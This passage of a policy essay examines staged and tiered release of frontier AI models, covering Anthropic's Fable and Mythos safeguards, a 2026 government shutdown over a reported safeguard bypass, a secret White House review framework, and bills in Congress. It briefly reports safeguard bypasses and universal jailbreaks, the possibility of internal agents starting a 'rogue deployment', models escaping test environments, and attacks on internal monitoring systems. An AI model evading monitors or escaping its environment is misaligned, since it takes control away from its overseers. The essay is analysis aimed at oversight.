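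The fallback happened in under 5% of Fable 5's sessions overall, but it affected some users more often. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. If biologists made up 2% of sessions and all of those sessions fell back, they would add only two percentage points to the average, but they would hardly ever get Fable's help with biology. Anthropic later updated the biology safeguards to substantially reduce false alarms, which gave the public access to more of the same model's abilities.

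Starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also required business customers to let it keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. This lets the company see problems that a partner doesn't report. Some customers can now use Fable 5.2 without this requirement while Anthropic prepares a system that monitors data in the customer's own storage.

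Since October, Anthropic has offered vetted security users three tiers of access. Each tier includes the Mythos models, but with different safeguards:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Most users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team | Writing exploits and running authorised attacks | Organisations | 75 |
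| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

To apply for Defense Access, an independent researcher with a paid plan needs government identification and a description of the work. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Applicants for Red Team Access need much more, including background checks on staff and evidence of past security work.

### Publishing the weights last

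Another commenter on Stein-Perlman's post argued that staged release implies not publishing a model's weights immediately, and that this matters most for models as powerful as the current frontier. Some companies do wait. Elon Musk's xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, about four months after launching it as a chatbot. It published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, a year after Grok 2 came out, and by then it was already selling Grok 4. In July 2026, Moonshot waited a few weeks at most to publish the weights of Kimi K3.

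A company can also try sending the weights to a small group first. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online for anyone to download. If a Daybreak Red customer is dishonest, OpenAI can close the account, but one dishonest recipient of weights can supply everyone else by posting a copy.

The effect of waiting depends on what other developers have published in the meantime. At hacking, the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a company that waits a year to publish its best model's weights gives attackers little they don't already have. If it waits only three months, its model may be the strongest that anyone can download. The gap would grow if every developer waited for another to publish first, but a single developer could close it by releasing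 the weights of a leading model.

Publishing the weights also ends any limits on fine-tuning, scaffolding and the rate of use. Fable's classifiers are separate AI systems that run on the company's side, so they would not come with the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so publishing Fable 5's would also publish Mythos 5's.

Toh and Jain add that a developer's safety tests apply only to the version it tested. People who download a model can compress it, merge it with other models, fine-tune it or put it inside an agent, then post the result for others to change again. Nobody is required to repeat the safety tests on these versions. The developer's decision to release the weights therefore has to remain right even after people invent better ways to fine-tune and scaffold the model.

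Releasing a model's weights has benefits, but they don't reach everyone. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, points out that an openly licensed model can remain out of reach for people who lack the computing power, data or expertise to run it. A cheap hosted service may be more useful to them than the weights.

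### Stages and tiers

Stages are meant to end, while tiers can be permanent. If Heron's makers switch fine-tuning off until June, they expect to learn or fix something by then that makes it safe to switch on. A tier can depend on a lasting difference between users. Someone who tests banks' defences for a living will need exploits for as long as they do that job, while most people will never need them.

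Whether a company has promised wider release affects what outsiders can hold it to. If Heron still has no fine-tuning in July, customers can fairly complain that the company has broken its promise. Nobody could make that complaint about GPT-5.5-Cyber, because OpenAI never promised to release it to the public. OpenAI expected access to broaden as it got better at verifying users and monitoring misuse, but it set no date and didn't say how far access would go. Such a programme can admit more defenders every month and still never open to everyone.

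A company may also stage access for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic described its plan for Fable 5 subscriptions as a rollout "in stages". Subscribers would have had the model at no extra cost until June 22, then paid separately for it until Anthropic had enough computing capacity to make it a standard part of their plans again.

A restriction tied to one model's name can become outdated quickly. Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% on a hacking test called CVE Rediscovery, while the cheaper Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. Restricting Mythos 5.1 would have made little sense if Anthropic had then released Opus 5.5 without similar safeguards.

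Restrictions tied to a level of ability can also remain after they stop being useful. Anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Keeping Mythos 5 from the public therefore stops few determined attackers, while harmless users of Fable 5 still get weaker answers when a classifier flags their requests. Restricting the newest model still helps, since Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on the same test. A company that always restricts its newest model will always have a restricted tier, even if it eventually releases every ability in that tier.

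### Tiers run by regulators

OpenAI and Anthropic largely design their own tiers and choose who belongs in them. Toh and Jain argue that regulators should do this instead, and propose the Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM). National AI safety institutes would place each system in one of three tiers, using criteria published by an international body. Tier 1, for learning, would contain less capable systems that anyone could use anonymously or download. Tier 2, for research and development, would require identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability. Tier 3 would contain the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use and nobody could download.

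The regulator would look at a system's capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences are in the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. Each of these gives a tier from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest. Suppose Heron's makers offer it as a teaching aid, which suggests Tier 1. Its capability and field both suggest Tier 2, but it can work unsupervised for days, which puts it in Tier 3.

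Toh and Jain distinguish MAIAM from staged release, which they describe as a developer's choice about its own product. MAIAM would set rules for who may use a system, with no commitment to widen access. Its main attraction is that the company selling a model would no longer decide how dangerous the model is.

The proposal leaves the hardest decisions open. It limits access by the formula X ≤ B(C, A, D, S), where X is how widely people can use the system and B is the widest access the regulator allows. B must not rise as capability (C), autonomy (A) or the possible consequences (D) increase, and must not fall as demonstrated safety (S) improves. The formula gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so two regulators could both follow it and put the same model in different tiers.

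Taking the highest tier would also restrict many systems that the public already uses. The top level of MAIAM's autonomy scale includes systems that can start other agents, and a system at that level moves towards Tier 3. Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand agents, and Anthropic sells it to individuals. A good safety record can loosen the conditions within a tier but can't move a system below the tier its capability requires. A regulator could treat Fable and Mythos as separate systems because their safeguards differ, but the proposal does not explain how to classify one model with two sets of filters.

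It is also unclear whether a system would ever move down a tier. MAIAM describes Tier 3 systems as being "at or near the frontier", which would let Mythos 5 move down as newer models overtake it. But MAIAM also says tests of dangerous capabilities should largely decide the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3. If the threshold on those tests stays fixed, a model that can help build a biological weapon will stay in Tier 3 even after newer models overtake it.

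Toh and Jain acknowledge several other weaknesses. The science of testing models is still young, restricting the best models concentrates power, and weights can leak. Some developers will publish regardless, so the proposal needs regulators to cooperate across borders, and it would make dangerous releases rarer but would not end them. For example, American and British regulators could have put Kimi K3.1 Pro in Tier 3, but Moonshot could still have published the weights unless China had enforced the same rule.

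## Who chooses the first users

Toh and Jain want regulators to set the rules for access, and in 2026 the US government began doing some of this without new legislation. Until then, American AI companies had generally chosen the first users of a new model themselves. In less than a month that summer, the government made Anthropic cut off its foreign users, persuaded OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners first, and then let both companies widen access.

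| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
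| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| July 9 | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to the public |
| August 4 | The White House shows AI companies its framework for reviewing new models |

### The executive order of June 2

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft of this one in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

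The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs US electronic spying, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Because the test covers only hacking, a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

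The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under this framework, the developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Suppose the makers of Heron plan to give it to forty organisations on February 1. Under the order, they could let the government use Heron from January 2 and pick the forty with officials' help. The order sets no date for public access and has no rule for what happens if the makers want to include a bank that officials distrust.

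Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That limits what agencies can do under the framework, but the order does not affect their other legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so if officials kept Heron for 60 days, its makers could not sue them for breaking the order.

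Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order sets no penalties for companies that decline to join its voluntary scheme, but that those companies may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or early access to other companies' models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

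### The order to switch off Fable 5

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday, June 12. Its ban on foreign nationals included those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic said the letter didn't explain the security concern, and that officials had described a way around Fable 5's safeguards only verbally. ChinaTalk reported that this concern apparently prompted the order, along with a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, whose researchers had found the bypass.

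The government relied on export-control law, under which sharing restricted technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. According to an article in War on the Rocks, it is unsettled whether these rules apply to a model that runs on American servers. A customer in Berlin who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, so it isn't obvious what has been exported. The article argues that even if the government was right about the danger, it needed a trusted, standard process for checking the evidence, but instead took one technology company's word over another's.

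Anthropic restored access in steps. It worked with the government and Amazon to review the report and trained a filter to block the technique. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reported that its researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

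It is unclear what Anthropic had to do to get this decision. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which could mean much more than blocking one technique. When Anthropic announced the models' return, it promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. It described these commitments as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals, but outsiders can't tell whether the government had made any of them a condition.

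The government's influence also seems to have outlasted the legal restriction. On June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about restoring access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones. On July 9, after the licence requirement had ended, Quartz (2026) still described the model as limited to a narrow set of American organisations.

Anthropic has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The proposed scale measures how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale would have given Anthropic and the government specific criteria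 to argue over in June. But the companies drafting it sell AI models or services built on them, so the government would need its own way to check the scores.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's shutdown. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity policy and the other of science policy, then asked the company to limit the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

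On June 26, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a preview of three models, of which Sol was the strongest. Only about 20 partners could use them, and only through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models were not available in ChatGPT.

Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI's announcement says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described sending names and getting feedback, but also that the government had to clear customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information quoted in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security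 concerns* (McNeal, 2026). If Altman's description is right, officials could veto any partner.

Sol had not reached Cyber Critical, the most dangerous level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own rules. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still gave its own reasons for a phased release. It said that a test threshold can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and that Sol was a large step up in ability. It also wanted to learn whether its new safeguards would interrupt legitimate work.

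Those reasons support a cautious launch, but they don't explain why the government should see the names. OpenAI said it limited the preview at the government's request, and that it agreed because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release. It objected to making such a process "the long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners.

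OpenAI began the public release on July 9, 13 days after the preview started. During those 13 days, CAISI evaluated the model and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman told CNBC that reviewers had raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve, in a "collaborative back and forth" that involved Lutnick, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director. OpenAI had also planned for human testers to attack the safeguards for two more weeks.

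It is harder to say how much the product changed. IT Brief UK reported at the public launch that security professionals would need hardware-backed passkeys to keep access to OpenAI's most cyber-focused models. OpenAI was also taking further steps to restrict high-risk organisations and places. But it reported running automated attacks on its safeguards for roughly 700,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, about the same figure it had given on June 26, so most of that testing had happened before the preview began.

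The restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted thirteen days, which was also too short to give defenders much of a head start. Even Mozilla needed weeks to fix what Mythos Preview found in Firefox. The restriction mainly gave the government time to test the model, which it could have done without choosing any of OpenAI's customers.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework. On August 3 a White House official said they had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The executive order classifies the test but not the framework, and the official replied that the government doesn't have to publicise everything unclassified.

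The next day, White House staff went through the text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). People briefed on the meetings described parts of the text to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, but the text doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several agencies carry out the review and asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch.

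During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who uses them, and access is limited for employees, which Nolan takes to mean the company's own staff. If Nolan is right, the framework also affects deployment inside a company, which rules about public release usually don't cover. A 30-day limit on internal use might harm a company more than a 30-day delay in selling the model.

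The framework doesn't cover open-weight models, so officials can review Mythos-class models from American companies while anyone can download a comparable Chinese one. Nolan reported that companies working on open models were unsure whether they could submit them for review. Opinions differed on whether the exclusion would help these companies: they face fewer obstacles, but customers may prefer models that seem to have the government's approval.

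The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner listed basic things the public still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The secrecy makes it very hard to judge how well the framework has worked. OpenAI and Anthropic both limited new models to approved users in November, but without seeing the rules, outsiders can't tell whether the government reviewed those models or helped choose the users.

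### Criteria, appeals and favouritism

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and later became a critic of it, argued that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. According to Roytburg and Nolan, critics warn that without published criteria or an appeal process, the government can decide which companies reach the market, and a rejected company has no legal recourse.

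The complaints about the lack of published criteria and the lack of an appeal are connected. If two small security firms ask for early access to Heron and the government clears only one, it may have refused the other because of a suspicious investor, or because the founder had criticised the president. To challenge the refusal effectively, the firm would need both published criteria to point to and someone required to hear its complaint.

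Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking test, developers could train their models on the questions and attackers would learn which skills the government worries about. But an examination board can keep its questions secret and still publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the appeals procedure. The government could likewise publish the criteria for trusted partners and a deadline for decisions, and give rejected applicants whatever reasons it could safely share.

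Groups that want opposite things from AI policy have objected to the secrecy. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours light regulation and expects the scheme to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook can't protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a left-right coalition was asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan argues that the secrecy favours the big companies that have read the framework, because they can plan a launch around the rules, while a startup may not know whether its next model will need a review.

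There is reason to fear favouritism in the choice of first users, but it is hard to demonstrate. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* warned in June that the order gives the administration a role in choosing who joins programmes such as Project Glasswing. The government also had other interests in OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government equity stake, which would give officials a financial interest in a company whose launches they review. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found in August that one Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech, but an appeals court upheld a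 parallel designation in September.

In June, Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5, which its customers were already using, while OpenAI got advance notice and lost no existing service. Timing may explain this apparent inequality, because Fable 5 was already public when the government learned of the bypass and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was not. Published rules would let outsiders check whether it does.

Foreign users had the least say. The June 12 order singled them out by nationality, and Mythos 5 returned first to American organisations. A British water company and an American one may run the same control software with the same flaw, but in late June only the American one could have been approved to look for it with Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* reported alarm among foreign governments about relying on American AI, and an open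 letter from cybersecurity leaders asking the administration to reverse the ban. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that the question of who may use these models is quietly moving out of open political debate.

### The case for government selection

The government may know things about an applicant that the developer does not, for example that a respectable-looking security firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service. Officials may also know which power companies or hospitals hostile states are trying to break into, but may be unable to tell the developer without exposing a source. The Congressional Research Service adds that an early review gives agencies time to study how a model could help attackers and defenders, and so to spot dangers before the public has it.

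Officials can also provide a model to defenders that a seller would overlook. The June order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's first Glasswing partners were mostly large technology companies. They were a sensible choice because their software protects many other people, but a seller is unlikely to favor a rural hospital with one IT worker as a launch partner. A public body could make sure such hospitals get both the model and help using it.

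Leicht's *Locked Down* describes the view of security hawks that giving everyone highly capable AI would arm the state's enemies and weaken its monopoly on violence. It contrasts this view with the fear that governments will use the danger as a reason to control the technology. Even some people wary of regulation accept a limited government role. A policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the June order was imperfect but "a step in the right direction".

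These arguments are much stronger for letting the government exclude dangerous applicants and add neglected ones than for having it approve every customer. OpenAI doesn't need an official to decide whether a well-known browser maker should test GPT-5.6. The government could instead give companies a list of organisations they must not admit, as it already does for banks with sanctions, and let them choose among everyone else.

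### When the seller chooses

A company that picks its own first users has conflicts of interest. It may prefer large customers, or partners likely to praise the product. A security firm that depends on early access to Heron may hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding for fear of losing its place in the next preview. The choice also matters to the chosen users' commercial rivals. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the first day of Glasswing, which could have helped them compete against any security company that Anthropic left out.

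A company doesn't have to explain its choices to the public either. Anthropic invited the first Glasswing partners, and the companies it left out had no more right of appeal than those the government might reject. Programmes open to applications are somewhat better. Anthropic publishes what each tier of its verification programme allows and what evidence applicants need, so a rejected applicant can at least compare its application with the requirements.

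An organisation that Anthropic rejects can still try OpenAI or Google. If the government rejects it, all three may have to turn it away. The government can also put pressure on companies through contracts, export rules and court cases, while an AI company can mostly just withhold its own product. These are good reasons to expect more of the government than of a company in publishing criteria and hearing appeals.

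Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments, even though it lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks. It wants the law to provide a process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law could also stop a company from choosing unsuitable users, but only if it covered the limited preview as well as the public launch.

### The bills before Congress

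In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the September draft, none would override stronger state laws.

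| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Create a regulator that can block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some harms and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |

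The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would change the most about a launch. Under the June order, a company can decline to take part. If it does take part, the review lasts at most 30 days, after which the company can go ahead even if the government has not reached a decision. Under a rule that requires approval, the company has to wait, so a slow regulator can delay a launch even if it has no objection. The rule would therefore need a deadline and enough expert staff to meet it.

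Requiring approval would not by itself settle who gets a model first. If "release" in the final law covers only general availability, Heron's makers could still choose their forty organisations themselves and let them use the model for months. If it also covers a limited preview, the regulator would have to decide whether to approve the model before the first partner got access, and might end up approving the list of partners too. Congress could avoid another customer-by-customer process by having the regulator approve the safeguards and the criteria for choosing partners, and letting the company choose the partners themselves.

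Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides which models it covers. A civilian regulator could still use a classified test, but Congress and the courts could examine its other decisions more easily.

Senator Schiff also backed independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), and wanted the law to require them at every company. The SAFE AI Act similarly includes government evaluators, who could see which organisations a company invited to a preview and which it turned down, and could notice if it favoured its biggest customers. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, more than twice the seven months between the launch of Mythos Preview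 and the release of a comparable model that anyone could download.

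## What waiting costs and whether staging is needed

Staged release makes everyone except a new model's first users wait, no matter who chooses those users. Waiting has drawbacks, and even some people who worry about dangerous AI doubt that it achieves much.

### The case that staging adds little

Zach Stein-Perlman asked companies to launch models without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, but was still "kinda skeptical" of staged release. At the time, few new models were much better than the ones people already had, so Stein-Perlman saw little need to smooth out such small steps. Stein-Perlman also argued that a company wouldn't need staging if it found a model's dangerous abilities before launch, left a margin for any its tests missed, made its safeguards hard to break, and monitored requests and fine-tuning data for misuse.

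If a company's tests catch 99% of serious problems before launch and its safeguards contain 90% of the rest, only one serious problem in 1,000 is left for a staged launch to catch. If the tests catch 80% and the safeguards contain half of the rest, one in ten is left.

Stein-Perlman thought that staging mattered more if companies were bad at assessing risks or preventing misuse, and that it would matter more once a fairly small advance could enable catastrophic misuse. Stein-Perlman also thought that no company was doing everything else very well yet.

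These conditions held for hacking in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a larger jump in ability than in most earlier releases. Anthropic also admitted that it found oversights late in its evaluations that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities. Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of the objective tests, so the company relied more on trends and on its staff's impressions.

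Safeguards were also weaker than the argument requires. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that British and American government testers found universal jailbreaks in unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters. The companies used those findings to strengthen the filters, so testing before release helped. But in November 2026 Anthropic still considered its filters too weak for more capable models.

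The case for staging is weaker for risks other than hacking. Anthropic judged that the risk of a catastrophe from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone, though it was very uncertain about this.

Most releases in 2026 were also much smaller advances. Opus 4.7 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, and Opus 5.5 roughly matched a model the public already had. Holding either back for months would have prevented little harm. Stein-Perlman's request covered only models that might be noticeably better than any released model at some task useful for misuse, which is still a sensible limit for long restrictions. Releasing even a minor update to only 5% of users for a few days can make sense, because the delay is short and it limits how many people a fault like GPT-4o's flattery can reach.

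### What excluded users lose

The first outside users of Mythos Preview could use it only for cybersecurity, although Anthropic described it as substantially better than its earlier models at reasoning, office work and helping with research too. A chemist or an accountant therefore had to wait nine weeks, until Anthropic released Fable 5, for abilities that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

Good estimates of this kind of loss are hard to find. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asked a related question in September about the benefits people would lose if companies slowed the training of new models. Guthmann had not seen a great analysis of it.

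The nearest figure for the cost of waiting is the value of all AI chatbots together. The working paper *What is Generative AI Worth?* draws on surveys that asked American adults how much money they would want to give up tools such as ChatGPT and Claude for a month. In March 2026 the average among users was $124.50. Across 115 million users, that comes to about $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what people pay.

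A delayed launch takes away only the difference between the new model and the ones people can already use. Nobody knows how large that difference is, so the table shows what American consumers would lose under three guesses:

| Extra value of the new model | Loss over 13 days (the GPT-5.6 preview) | Loss over nine weeks (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $60 million | $300 million |
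| 5% | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| 20% | $1.2 billion | $5.9 billion |

At 5%, the nine-week wait costs about $13 per user. These amounts leave out businesses and everyone outside the United States. The cost also varies widely between users. Half would have given up their chatbots for a month for $11.40 or less, so a minority who value them highly account for most of the total.

Waiting can cause losses much worse than a few dollars. Amodei, who wants AI companies to slow down, wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a new model would speed up the search for a treatment, withholding it from medical researchers could lead to deaths. A defender outside the group given early access might suffer a break-in that the model could have helped prevent, but releasing the model to everyone at once would also have given it to attackers.

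Excluded users can also turn to other companies. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* describes the gap between the leading models as small. If a rival's public model is nearly as good, people who have to wait lose little, but the restriction also protects people less because attackers can use the rival's model too. A restriction gives the most protection for the least loss to excluded users when a model is far ahead of its rivals at something dangerous and only slightly ahead at everything else. If it is far ahead at everything, the company can try to withhold the dangerous capability and release the rest, as Anthropic did by releasing Fable 5 with filters.

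Waiting costs the developer money too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that companies recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. If rivals match a model 20 weeks after its developer finishes it, a nine-week wait uses up 45% of the developer's lead. Ball also doubted that anyone would build $100 billion data centres to serve about a hundred approved companies.

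### What the company's own staff can use

Anthropic's employees started using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the first Glasswing partners and 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5. Charnock and colleagues report that staff estimated the model made them four times as productive on average. Research as a whole sped up by less than that. Anthropic concluded that the model was not producing two years of progress in one, but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

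Staged release protects people from what outsiders might do with a model, but it does nothing about harm that starts inside the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made this point in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Crash-testing cars before sale makes sense because the main danger is to their buyers. But an AI model can do damage before anyone buys it, for example if a thief copies the weights, an employee misuses it, or it takes harmful actions on the company's own computers.

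Companies also tend to run models with fewer restrictions internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that researchers at these companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A model used internally may also be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

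METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally. It concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months. Over the summer, models from all four companies escaped their test environments. The assessment depended on the companies' cooperation, since any of them could have quietly withdrawn before METR published.

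Waiting may also widen the gap between insiders and everyone else, because staff can use the new model to build its successor while the public still has the old one. Some researchers expect companies to stop releasing their best models altogether. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews in which 20 people gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models able to do AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One participant thought companies would train a large model, use it to make cheaper ones, and sell only those.

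Many AI laws and bills focus on what companies sell. Kwon and Casper found that a 2025 federal bill would have let regulators enforce its rules only once a company released a system externally. Under such a law, a company that takes longer to stage a launch can use the model internally for longer without being subject to the rules. Laws in California and New York do cover internal use, but they don't define how extensive that use must be before the rules apply.

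Staging internal use as well as public release is a better answer than releasing the model sooner, which would narrow the gap but leave the internal dangers in place. Anthropic held its first 24-hour review before opening Mythos Preview to most of its staff, to make sure the model would not damage the company's systems. A day is short, and the company has since tried longer delays. Outsiders can help too, as when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

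Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how their internal models differ from the public ones, how long the models work without human direction, and roughly how many employees can use them. Companies could give regulators the sensitive details and publish a summary. The proposal covers any model that does important work inside the company, even if customers can use it too. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as use only within the developer. By that definition, a model would no longer count as internally deployed once the first partner got access, even though staff would still be using it with far greater permissions.

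### The company that waits and the company that doesn't

A company that delays a launch can keep improving the model, so it falls behind in sales more than in technology. It may lose customers to a rival, and the public may face the same risks anyway if the rival releases a similar model.

Suppose two companies, A and B, have each finished a model that is very good at hacking. Each can release it now or wait until its safeguards are ready. The market is worth 10. If they release at the same time, they get 5 each, but if one releases first, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Waiting together costs each of them 1 in delayed sales. If either releases now, attackers use its model, and the damage turns the public and the government against the whole industry, which costs each company 3.

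| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −1, B gets 5 |
| **A releases now** | A gets 5, B gets −1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by releasing, whether B waits (5 instead of 4) or releases (2 instead of −1). B faces the same choice, so both release and get 2 each, although both would have got 4 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A company that waits alone gets the worst result and does not prevent attacks, because attackers need only one model.

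Suppose a law fines any company that releases early. A fine below 1 does not change either company's choice. With a fine between 1 and 3, waiting is better only for a company that expects its rival to wait too, so each needs some way to check on the other. A fine above 3 makes waiting the better choice whatever the other company does.

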